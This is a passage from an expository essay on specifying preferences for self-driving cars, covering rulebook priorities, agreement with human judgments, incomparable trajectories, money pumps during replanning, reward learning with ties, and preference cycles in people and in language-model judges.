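Average error values can still show differences that the counterexample rates miss. In near-accident scenarios with vehicles only, both agents broke at least one rule in nearly every drive, but the path follower's average error value was 0.470 and the learned agent's was 0.252, on a scale where 1 means violating every rule. The path follower probably broke the highest-ranked rules more often, since they carry most of the weight in the error value. Comparisons between rows of the table are less reliable because the scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists use a different rulebook from the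 others. Chang and colleagues warned in 2024 that the error value may not be suitable for comparing results across rulebooks.

### Comparing a rulebook with people

ScenicRules tests whether its rulebook matches human preferences using Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset from 2021 with 576 simulated drives through 92 scenarios. Sixty-five experienced drivers watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgments about 1,682 pairs of drives. A Bradley–Terry model combined the judgments into one score per drive, and the drive with the higher score counts as the one people prefer.

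The scenarios are limited to sunny weather on two maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users don't react to the car. Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a video.

The table shows how often each method picked the same drive as the crowd:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
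| Rulebook from 2021, plus a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The dataset's creators tested logistic regression, which learns a weight for each rule from the labels; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook left 118 pairs incomparable, so a decision tree trained on the labels decided those. The results vary by about two percentage points between test splits, so the differences in the table are small by comparison. It is still impressive that the experts' rulebook came so close to the methods trained on the labels.

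Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, because the median annotator agreed with the crowd's verdict only about 84% of the time. But a rulebook could agree with the verdict more often than that, because the combined verdict is less noisy than one person's opinion. Noise also can't fully explain the 2021 rulebook's errors. On pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed, that rulebook and its decision tree were still wrong 13% of the time, compared with 7% for the random forest.

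Some of these errors come from strict priority. In one pair of drives, the car passed a vehicle on its right much too closely in the first and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the second. All 14 annotators preferred the second drive. The 2021 rulebook ranked the first higher because it places staying on the correct side of the road above clearance from vehicles, so a negligible violation decided the ranking.

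The overall percentage counts all errors equally, which favors the learned methods. In another pair, one drive ended in a collision with a vehicle and the other in a collision with a pedestrian. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, and the 2021 rulebook also ranked it higher. The random forest ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher. A designer might reasonably accept several points less agreement to rule out that mistake.

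### Different priorities for different scenarios

Chang and colleagues also let the priorities vary between scenarios. They left out the progress and comfort rules, which were hard to test with the dataset, and kept the safety-critical group on top. For each scenario, they searched for the order of the other four groups that best matched the crowd's judgments. Agreement rose from 81% to 86%.

That gain amounts to about 84 pairs, or roughly one per scenario. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and a scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so some order may fit slightly better by chance. The researchers describe no held-out test for this step, and part of the improvement is probably overfitting. Even with the best order for each scenario, 14% of the pairs are still ranked wrong. Reordering these groups can't fix those errors, so they must have other causes, such as the violation scores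 or noisy labels.

One scenario does suggest a real difference between people's priorities and the default rulebook's. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default rulebook makes it change lanes to gain clearance. Most people preferred that the car hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned rulebook therefore ranks predictable behavior above clearance in this scenario.

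A designer could still formally combine 92 rankings into one preorder that leaves drives from different scenarios incomparable, because a car only has to choose between trajectories that start from the same situation. But the designer would then need priorities for every kind of situation, which is close to the list of cases that a ranking was supposed to replace.

A better solution, where it works, is to put the context into the rules. The designer could split the clearance rule into one for gaps that the car closes, ranked above predictable behavior, and one for gaps that a pedestrian closes, ranked below it. The same priorities would then apply everywhere. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations in this way, and Censi and colleagues similarly separated collisions that are the car's fault from those that others cause.

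A poorly chosen score can also make priorities appear to change. The 2024 paper on falsification proposes priorities that change during a drive. Staying in the lane ranks first while an obstruction is far ahead, and avoiding the obstruction ranks first once the car gets close. Without this switch, the car might cross the center line too early. But the paper's lane rule measures only the largest distance outside the lane, so crossing early scores no worse than crossing late. If the rule measured time spent outside the lane, a fixed rulebook with avoidance on top would make the car cross as late as it safely can.

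In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to decide which of seven driving rules should count in each scene. They tested it on drives that people had labeled reasonable or unreasonable. A standard score that always uses the same rules ranked a reasonable drive above an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the model chose the rules, this rose to 79%. However, the researchers built the dataset from human drives that did badly on the standard rules, so the test exaggerates how poorly fixed rules work in ordinary traffic. The method also gives up a guarantee that a rulebook provides, because the model can switch off any rule, including the one about collisions.

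### The same verdict for a different reason

A rulebook can explain its verdicts by naming the rule that decided them. Chang and colleagues tested how much this depends on the wording of the rules by changing one definition at a time:

| Change | Agreement with the crowd | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
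| Classify vehicles as front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's center, not the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

Classifying vehicles by the car's heading hardly affected agreement with people, but it changed the deciding rule 251 times. Many of these changes may be harmless, for instance if a vehicle that used to count as in front now counts as on the left. They still matter to an investigator who wants to know why one drive ranked above another.

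They also limit what developers can conclude from the agreement figure. Two versions of a rulebook can match the crowd equally well on these 92 scenarios while relying on different rules, and those rules may lead to opposite verdicts in a new scenario. More pairs of the same kind would do little to distinguish them. Developers would learn more by asking people about pairs on which the versions disagree. For the two ways of classifying vehicles, the dataset contains only 23 such pairs.

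## Outcomes that the ranking leaves incomparable

A designer who ranks drives can leave two of them incomparable, such as squeezing past an obstacle inside the lane (*b*) and crossing the lane boundary to pass with enough clearance (*c*). Someone who judges pairs of drives for a dataset usually has to pick one. Leaving pairs incomparable spares the designer decisions that nobody can justify. But it also means that a car can, at every step, choose an option that no alternative outranks and still end up with a worse drive than it could have had.

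### The small-improvement test

Suppose the desired clearance is 1.5 meters. Trajectory *b* stays in the lane and passes at 0.5 meters, while *c* crosses the line by 1 meter and passes at 1.5 meters. A designer who prefers neither might consider them equally good or might be unable to rank them. Comparing *c* with *b*⁺, a slightly better version of *b* that passes at 0.6 meters, can distinguish these cases. If the designer considered *b* and *c* equally good, then by transitivity they would prefer *b*⁺ to *c*. If the designer doesn't prefer *b*⁺ to *c*, then *b* and *c* are incomparable.

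A rulebook that leaves lane keeping and clearance unordered gives this result, because *b*⁺ still has worse clearance than *c*. If the designer instead merges the two rules by adding up the meters, *b* and *c* are tied at 1 rather than incomparable, and *b*⁺ beats *c* with a score of 0.9.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of this test to R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa in 1958. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two aren't equally good.

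A car's behavior doesn't reveal whether two options are tied or incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that both options can be Pareto optimal in either case, and that someone who picks one may have picked it arbitrarily.

### Why a designer leaves a pair open

Sometimes the designer doesn't care which of the two options the car takes. This is a tie if any small improvement to either option would make the designer prefer it, and a gap in the ranking otherwise.

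Sometimes a ranking leaves outcomes incomparable because the designer doesn't know which is better. For example, which trajectory is safer may depend on how often people open the doors of parked vehicles and how often oncoming traffic appears. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) also lists unclear options, lack of time and the computation required as reasons a comparison may stay unresolved. More data or more thought could resolve such comparisons.

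A designer may also hold that no fact settles the matter. Raz thought some options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Boot disagrees and thinks the small-improvement test supports Raz.

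Others, including John Broome, explain these cases by vagueness, arguing that "better" has borderline cases just as "bald" does. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test doesn't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from real incomparability. The test doesn't rule out ignorance either, because someone who has no idea whether *b* or *c* is safer won't be swayed by a 10-centimeter difference.

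Whether Raz, Chang or Broome is right makes little difference to verification, because a specification that requires only an unbeaten trajectory accepts both *b* and *c*. A gap caused by ignorance is different because resolving it takes more data. It would therefore help if designers recorded the reason for each gap.

### The case for leaving gaps

The main argument for leaving gaps in the ranking is that filling them means inventing a trade-off. Wang points out that engineers tune the weights in a car's planner on test scenarios, and that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

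Asking people for the trade-off may not help, because their answers depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programs for cleaning up a polluted beach. When 104 people chose directly between the programs, 48% picked the one that did better on pollution. Another 170 people stated what would make the two programs equally good, and 12% of their answers implied a preference for that program. A designer could derive precise weights from either group's answers, but they would conflict with the weights derived from the other group's.

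Gaps in the ranking also let people with more authority or local knowledge refine it later. Wang gives the example of a study that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. The researchers identified the policies that were worse than another policy on some criteria and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A self-driving car can't wait for people to make such a choice, so its developers have to give it a way to choose beforehand.

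### The case against

The objection to gaps in the ranking is that many trajectories may have none ranked above them, and a check for maximality passes all of these, including some the designer would reject.

Between *b* and *c*, each centimeter the car moves over the line gains a centimeter of clearance. If a rulebook measures both rules in centimeters and leaves them unordered, all 101 positions are unbeaten. Pass/fail scores would eliminate the 99 in between, because each of them violates both rules while *b* and *c* each violate only one. But those 99 include the compromises a designer might like best.

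If the designer has no view about any of these trajectories, the premise that the designer would reject some of them is false. But designers are usually unsure about moderate trade-offs and have firm views about extreme ones. Suppose a second vehicle is parked on the other side of the road, so that crossing the line by a meter gains only 1 centimeter of clearance. Hardly anyone would want the car to do this, but the rulebook doesn't rank it below *b*. Wang gives a more extreme example. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake serve different objectives, so an algorithm that filters only for Pareto optimality keeps both.

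The last premise is true by definition, since a maximality check only tests whether another available trajectory is better. The designer can add a separate pass mark, as Collin and colleagues do, or narrow the gap.

### Representing a gap with several utility functions

A designer can narrow a gap by limiting the acceptable trade-offs. Suppose a meter over the line is at least half as bad as a meter of missing clearance, and at most twice as bad. Two utility functions express this:

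> u₁ = −(2 × meters over the line + meters of missing clearance)
>
> u₂ = −(meters over the line + 2 × meters of missing clearance)

One trajectory is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both functions. Let *e* be the trajectory that crosses the line by a meter to gain a centimeter:

| Trajectory | Over the line | Missing clearance | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
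| *b*⁺ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| *e* | 1 | 0.99 | −2.99 | −2.98 |

Trajectory *b* now beats *e*, while *b* and *b*⁺ are still incomparable with *c*. A car that stays in its lane beats *c* once its missing clearance falls to 0.5 meters, whereas the original rulebook required full clearance. The 101 positions between *b* and *c* all remain unbeaten because they trade one meter for one meter, which is within the limits.

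*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) traces this approach to Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing people to decide when they can't choose violates their rationality. Aumann studied what remains of von Neumann–Morgenstern theory without the requirement to compare every pair. A single utility function can still agree with every strict preference, but it also ranks the pairs left open. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions avoids this. If a preorder on lotteries satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set represents it exactly, meaning that L ≽ M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's on every function in the set. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* extends the approach to cases in which the probabilities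 are unsettled too.

Wang suggests building agents with several reward functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If every function gives the same option the highest score, the agent prefers that option. If the functions conflict, the choice is hard. Wang hasn't tested this idea. Developers would have to distinguish this design from ensembles of learned reward models, where disagreement indicates a lack of data.

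When a set of utility functions represents the ranking, a gamble can beat an option that none of its possible outcomes beats. Suppose the best compromise available, *m*, crosses the line by 0.55 meters and falls 0.55 meters short on clearance, so it scores −1.65 on both functions. A coin flip between *b* and *c* has an expected score of −1.5 on both and therefore beats *m*, although neither *b* nor *c* does. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that a gamble should beat another only if one of its possible outcomes beats one of the other's. It proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and favors giving up independence. A designer who thinks the coin flip should not beat *m* has the same reason to distrust sets of utility functions.

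### How replanning can make things worse

A car that replans several times a second faces a further problem:

1. At the start, the car can follow *b*⁺ or *c*. Neither beats the other, so either choice is permissible, and it chooses *c*.
2. The car begins to steer left but has not yet reached the line. It replans. It can continue with *c* or return to the middle of its lane, but it has lost some room, so it would now pass at 0.5 meters instead of 0.6. That is trajectory *b*.
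3. Neither *b* nor *c* beats the other, so the car may choose *b*, and does.

The car ends up with *b* when it could have had the strictly better *b*⁺. Each choice was maximal among the options at that moment, but the completed trajectory isn't maximal among those available at the start. If the car picks at random whenever neither option is better, this happens a quarter of the time.

This can't happen with a tie. If *b*⁺ and *c* were tied, *c* would have to rank above *b*, so step 3 would be forbidden.

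Philosophers call such sequences money pumps, because a trader could offer each exchange and profit from the agent's loss. *there are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility, credits this two-step version to Chang. It also notes that the preferences never force the agent into the loss, since they also permit keeping *c* at the second step. But a verifier needs to show that the car won't take the loss, and the preferences alone don't rule it out.

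### Committing to one completion

One solution is to complete the ranking before the drive. If clearance comes first, or if u₂ alone is used, the car chooses *c* and keeps it. If lane keeping comes first, the car chooses *b*⁺ and keeps it. Every completion ranks *b*⁺ above *b*, so none permits the whole sequence.

The drawback is that someone still has to invent the trade-off. If developers do this inside the planner, regulators may never see it. A car could instead choose a completion of the ranking at random for each drive, which would avoid permanently favoring one side but make its behavior harder to predict.

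An auditor may be able to check this from one run if the planner logs the options it considered at each step, with their scores. If the developer has declared the completion, the auditor can check every choice against it. If not, the auditor can sometimes prove from one log that no completion fits, as when a car gives up *b*⁺ for *c* and then *c* for *b*. To check whether the car would use the same completion on another drive, the auditor has to compare runs.

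### Remembering what the car passed up

*there are no coherence theorems* proposes instead that an agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Once the car has turned down *b*⁺, it can't take *b*, so it stays with *c*. The designer doesn't have to rank *b* against *c* in general, and a car that was never offered *b*⁺ can still choose either.

The essay argues that this rule never requires acting against a preference if strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows its future options and plans ahead. Such an agent gives up *b*⁺ only if it can later reach something that isn't worse. But a car on the road often doesn't know its future options. If an oncoming vehicle appears after step 1 and makes *c* impossible, the car may be left with only *b* and stopping behind the obstacle. Both are worse than *b*⁺, so the rule forbids everything the car can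 do. A usable version would need a fallback, such as choosing a remaining option to which no other remaining option is preferred.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a related rule that covers chance events. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that it did not rank strictly below another of them at an earlier point. The rule applies only when the agent's current preferences don't settle the choice, so it never overrides a preference. The article proves that an agent following the rule avoids plans that are worse than another available plan, even under uncertainty.

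Critics reply that a car that always keeps *c* after turning down *b*⁺ behaves as if it preferred *c* to *b*, so the gap no longer exists in practice. The article answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but before that it could have gone to either. An agent that encounters options it had never considered is a harder case. The article proves that such an agent's preferences may become partly complete in effect, but only up to a limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options.

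Another drawback is that the right action now depends on the past. Two cars in the same position with the same options may have to act differently because only one of them turned down *b*⁺. Some decision theorists consider this irrational, since *b*⁺ is no longer available to either car. The car must also remember which options it has turned down, which may matter more to an engineer.

But the rule is easy to audit. An auditor with a log of the options and their scores can check whether, in a single run, the car ever took an option worse than one it had already passed up. The result is only as reliable as the log, because if the planner never considered *b*⁺, the log won't show that the car passed it up.

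### Incomplete preferences against an opponent

The discussion so far has assumed that nothing around the car is trying to help or hinder it. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) studies two-player games that involve chance, where the players have opposite preferences and either player's preferences may leave some outcomes incomparable. The method gives *rank* 0 to every outcome to which no other is preferred. It sets these aside, gives rank 1 to the outcomes that meet the same test among the rest, and continues until every outcome has a rank. An algorithm then finds the lowest rank that a player can guarantee with probability one, whatever the opponent does. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of ranks and to the square of the game's size.

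In one example, a drone on a five-by-five grid must deliver packages while another drone tries to stop it. The delivery drone prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them. It has no preference between delivering package 1 and delivering both of the others. The algorithm computes the best rank the delivery drone can guarantee from each starting cell. From some cells it can always achieve rank 0, and from others the opponent can prevent every delivery.

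Ranks order pairs that the designer left incomparable. If A beats B, C beats D, and there are no other preferences, then B and C are incomparable, but the ranks place C (rank 0) above B (rank 1). As with the error value in ScenicRules, adding an outcome unrelated to B can change this order. If the new outcome beats C, C drops to rank 1, level with B. The ranks are therefore one way to complete the designer's preferences, and the algorithm produces it without the designer's input.

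Kulkarni and colleagues also state that no other strategy dominates the one their algorithm returns, but this doesn't follow from a guaranteed rank. Suppose one strategy always leads to B, while another leads to A or D with equal chance. Both have a worst rank of 1, so the algorithm could return the first. The second dominates it by the paper's definition, because A beats B and B beats neither A nor D. Their proof that two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium assumes that an outcome's ranks for the two players always add up to the same number. This is false for an outcome that is incomparable with everything else, which has rank 0 for both players. The guaranteed rank doesn't depend on either claim.

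### What binary labels do to incomparable pairs

Unlike a designer, a learned reward model can't leave a pair incomparable. Suppose people split evenly between *b* and *c* and between *b*⁺ and *c*, but 90% prefer *b*⁺ to *b*. No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce all three results, because the even splits require all three outcomes to have equal returns. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that training then finds the closest set of probabilities the model can represent. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted model turns the two even splits into preferences, predicting that 64% prefer *b*⁺ to *c* and 64% prefer *c* to *b*.

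Developers often discard such pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that the developers of the language model Llama 3 left out pairs of similar responses at one stage of training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding ties. Developers may also discard weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days. They favored the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

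Discarding these pairs removes noise, but it also removes the evidence that people were undecided. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on reward models trained on majority labels. In one dataset, the model gave its favored response an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them had called the pair a tie, although 0.5 would be right for a tie. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in that dataset and 24% in another, mostly because of differences in taste or unclear prompts. The models scored these disputed pairs almost as decisively as those on which people agreed. A single score hides both disagreement within a group and one person's inability to choose, though the two are different.

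Ignoring ties also distorts the gaps between returns. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that the fitted gap is too small if people who see a tie must pick a side at random. Under the same model, discarding the ties makes the fitted gap too large. With a moderate tendency toward ties, a true gap of 1 comes out as about 0.9 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The natural fix is to give ties their own probability. *Reward Lightning* (2026) does this for a model that scores generated videos, and the scores of tied pairs move close together. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly checks whether the score gaps between equally correct answers are smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

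But recording *b* and *c* as a tie would wrongly imply that *b*⁺ beats *c*. Drago and colleagues therefore add "incomparable" as a fourth label and learn several utility functions instead of one. In their model, the probability of this label rises as the functions disagree more. With u₁ and u₂ and plausible settings for the model's other parameters, the probability is 82% for *b* and *c* and 80% for *b*⁺ and *c*. The small improvement barely changes this probability, as the test requires.

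Fitting such a model is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four labels sensibly has a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that is only locally best. This is because "incomparable" must be the most likely label when *b* is far ahead on one objective and *c* on the other, and also when their positions are reversed, but "tie" must be the most likely label halfway between these cases, where *b* and *c* are equal on both objectives. The designer also has to know how many objectives there are.

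The method depends on people using the fourth label correctly. Wang doubts that they can do this on a large scale, because few people distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. A behavioral sign might be more reliable, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* mentions a proposal to treat a pair as incomparable when someone will pay a small price to postpone the choice. Labelers could also apply the small-improvement test without knowing its name if developers asked them to compare *b* with *c* and later *b*⁺ with *c*. Developers would need to repeat each comparison many times, because people often reverse weak preferences.

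## Preferences that run in a cycle

A cycle in a ranking can leave a system with no acceptable outcome, whereas a gap can leave it with many. Suppose A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and only these three trajectories are available. Whichever one a controller produces, another available trajectory is preferred to it. No reward function fits these preferences either, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which would require A's score to be higher than itself.

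The machine that should shut down as late as possible had the same problem, but only because it had infinitely many possible runs, while a cycle can cause the problem with just three. A cycle also causes trouble during a run. A car that drops its current plan whenever it finds a better one would switch from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, and might still be switching when it reached the obstacle.

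### Three people with coherent rankings

Suppose a parked vehicle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop well behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line and pass with enough clearance. Stopping violates only a rule about progress, squeezing past violates only clearance, and crossing violates only lane keeping. Three people put these rules in different orders:

| Person | Rules, most important first | Ranking |
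|---|---|---|
| Ana | lane keeping, clearance, progress | stop ≻ squeeze ≻ cross |
| Ben | progress, lane keeping, clearance | squeeze ≻ cross ≻ stop |
| Chloe | clearance, progress, lane keeping | cross ≻ stop ≻ squeeze |

Each person has a good rulebook, but if they vote on the options in pairs, the majority's preferences form a cycle: Ana and Chloe prefer stopping to squeezing past, Ana and Ben prefer squeezing past to crossing, and Ben and Chloe prefer crossing to stopping. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

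Voting on the rules instead of the trajectories can also produce a cycle. Two of the three people put lane keeping above clearance, two put clearance above progress, and two put progress above lane keeping. Regulators who settled priorities by majority vote, one pair at a time, could therefore end up with a set of priorities that isn't a rulebook.

Majority preferences can't cycle if the only question is how much clearance to leave, and each person has a favorite distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948.

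In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, provided no pair is exactly tied. They also show that checking triples is enough to rule out cycles. In a cycle of four, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, the majority must prefer either C to A, which makes A, B and C a cycle, or A to C, which makes A, C and D a cycle.

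A program that fits a reward model to cyclic preferences gives no warning. If Ana, Ben and Chloe judge all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives the three options equal returns. If nobody compares crossing with stopping, the model predicts that 80% of people prefer stopping, although two-thirds prefer crossing. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that whenever a Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted model depends on which pairs are sampled.

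### A judge who ignores small differences

One judge is enough to produce a cycle. Under strict priority, a negligible gain in clearance outweighs any loss of time, so a designer might add a tolerance: prefer the trajectory with more clearance if the difference exceeds 0.5 meters, and otherwise prefer the faster one. Consider three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 10 s |
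| B | 1.4 m | 12 s |
| C | 1.8 m | 14 s |

A and B differ in clearance by 0.4 meters, so A wins because it is faster. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.8 meters, so C beats A because it leaves more clearance. The cycle arises because "within 0.5 meters of each other" isn't transitive, since it holds between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C.

The thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks don't have this problem, because they apply to each trajectory's own score. Suppose the designer decides that 1.4 meters is enough. A falls short by 0.4 meters, while B and C both meet the threshold and so tie on clearance. B is faster than C, so B ≻ C ≻ A. Each trajectory's clearance score is the same whatever it is compared with, so the transitivity proof for rulebooks applies. Sorting scores into bins works for the same reason, though a negligible gain still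 decides the comparison if it crosses a bin edge.

A planner could avoid a fixed edge by finding the largest available clearance, keeping every trajectory whose clearance is within 0.5 meters of it, and picking the fastest of those. With all three trajectories available, it keeps B and C and picks B. If C becomes unavailable, the largest clearance is 1.4 meters, so A also qualifies and the planner picks A. This procedure always picks something, but its choices don't come from a ranking, because no scores for the three trajectories make B the best in the first case and A the best in the second.

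### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a rule of the same form to look for cycles in people's preferences. He offered students five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability by 1/24, ending with *e*, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds between *a* and *e*.

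Tversky screened 18 students and invited back the eight whose answers fit this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times. For six of the eight, the majority choices contained a cycle, and for five of these the result was statistically significant. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

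Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are. He also showed the same gambles to 36 students he had not screened, and 13 met the screening criterion, though they made only three choices per pair. When he doubled the steps in probability, only six did.

### Changing rankings or a real cycle?

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) explains that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because of his statistical analysis. He counted *x* as preferred to *y* if a student chose *x* over *y* more than half the time. But a person whose ranking changes from day to day can appear to have cyclic preferences under that rule without ever having them.

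Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the three possible places changes. Over many weeks, she makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time: the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. Her three teaching days produce a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do.

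Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if every choice comes from some coherent ranking, the three frequencies can add up to at most 2. The professor's frequencies add up to exactly 2. For Tversky's student, the frequencies for *a* over *c*, *c* over *e* and *e* over *a* add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, which is above the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the standard error is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many datasets, some from experiments designed to produce cycles, and found violations no more often than chance would explain. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices between gambles fit any tolerance rule of Tversky's type.

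Real cycles in one person's preferences therefore seem to be uncommon, at least for gambles. But a program with the 0.5-meter tolerance ranks A above B, B above C and C above A every time, so its frequencies add up to 3, which changes of mood can't explain.

### How often majorities cycle

There are six ways to rank three options without ties. If three people each pick one of the six at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues instead drew the population shares of the six rankings at random and got a cycle about 6% of the time.

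Cycles become much more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose three people rank 30 options at random, and we divide the options into ten separate triples. Each triple has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a cycle is 44%. With 99 options it is 85%, and with 300 it is 99.7%. The chance of a cycle among all the options is higher still, because these figures count only a small share of the possible triples.

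Liu and colleagues prove that, for three or more people, the chance of having *no* cycle falls exponentially with the number of options. Their result also covers people who tend to agree. In their version of the *Luce model*, every option has a weight. A person ranks the options by picking a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picking the next from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. The weights can differ but must stay within fixed bounds regardless of the number of options.

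The theorem assumes that everyone has a strict ranking, drawn independently from the same weights, and that the weights are bounded, so no option is so bad that hardly anyone would prefer it. But a car's candidate trajectories include many that everyone would reject and many near-copies that people would rank alike. The theorem shows that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are coherent, but it doesn't estimate how often a real dataset contains cycles.

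A cycle is also harmless if some other option beats everything in it. An option that a majority prefers to each of the others is a *Condorcet winner*. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three options form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the fourth is the only maximal option. Under the Luce model, Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of options grows, though more slowly. With three people, quadrupling the number of options roughly halves the chance of having a Condorcet winner.

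### Cycles in language models used as judges

Developers often have a language model compare responses in place of people, which makes it cheap to collect every pair in a triple. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The published rates are mostly lower, though none of these judges is a current model:

- Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found intransitive judgments on 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.
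- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.
- *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 2% for one set of GPT-4o labels.

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies use different responses and scoring methods. For instance, cycles can't occur if a judge scores each response separately and a program compares the average scores. There is less evidence on human labels, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

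Part of the problem is *position bias*, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. It affected GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96% of instructions, which explains why its rate is close to that of a coin flip. Xu and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles, even on instructions where the order affected none of its choices. The cycles were most common when the competing responses came from models of similar quality. Letting the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of intransitive judgments.

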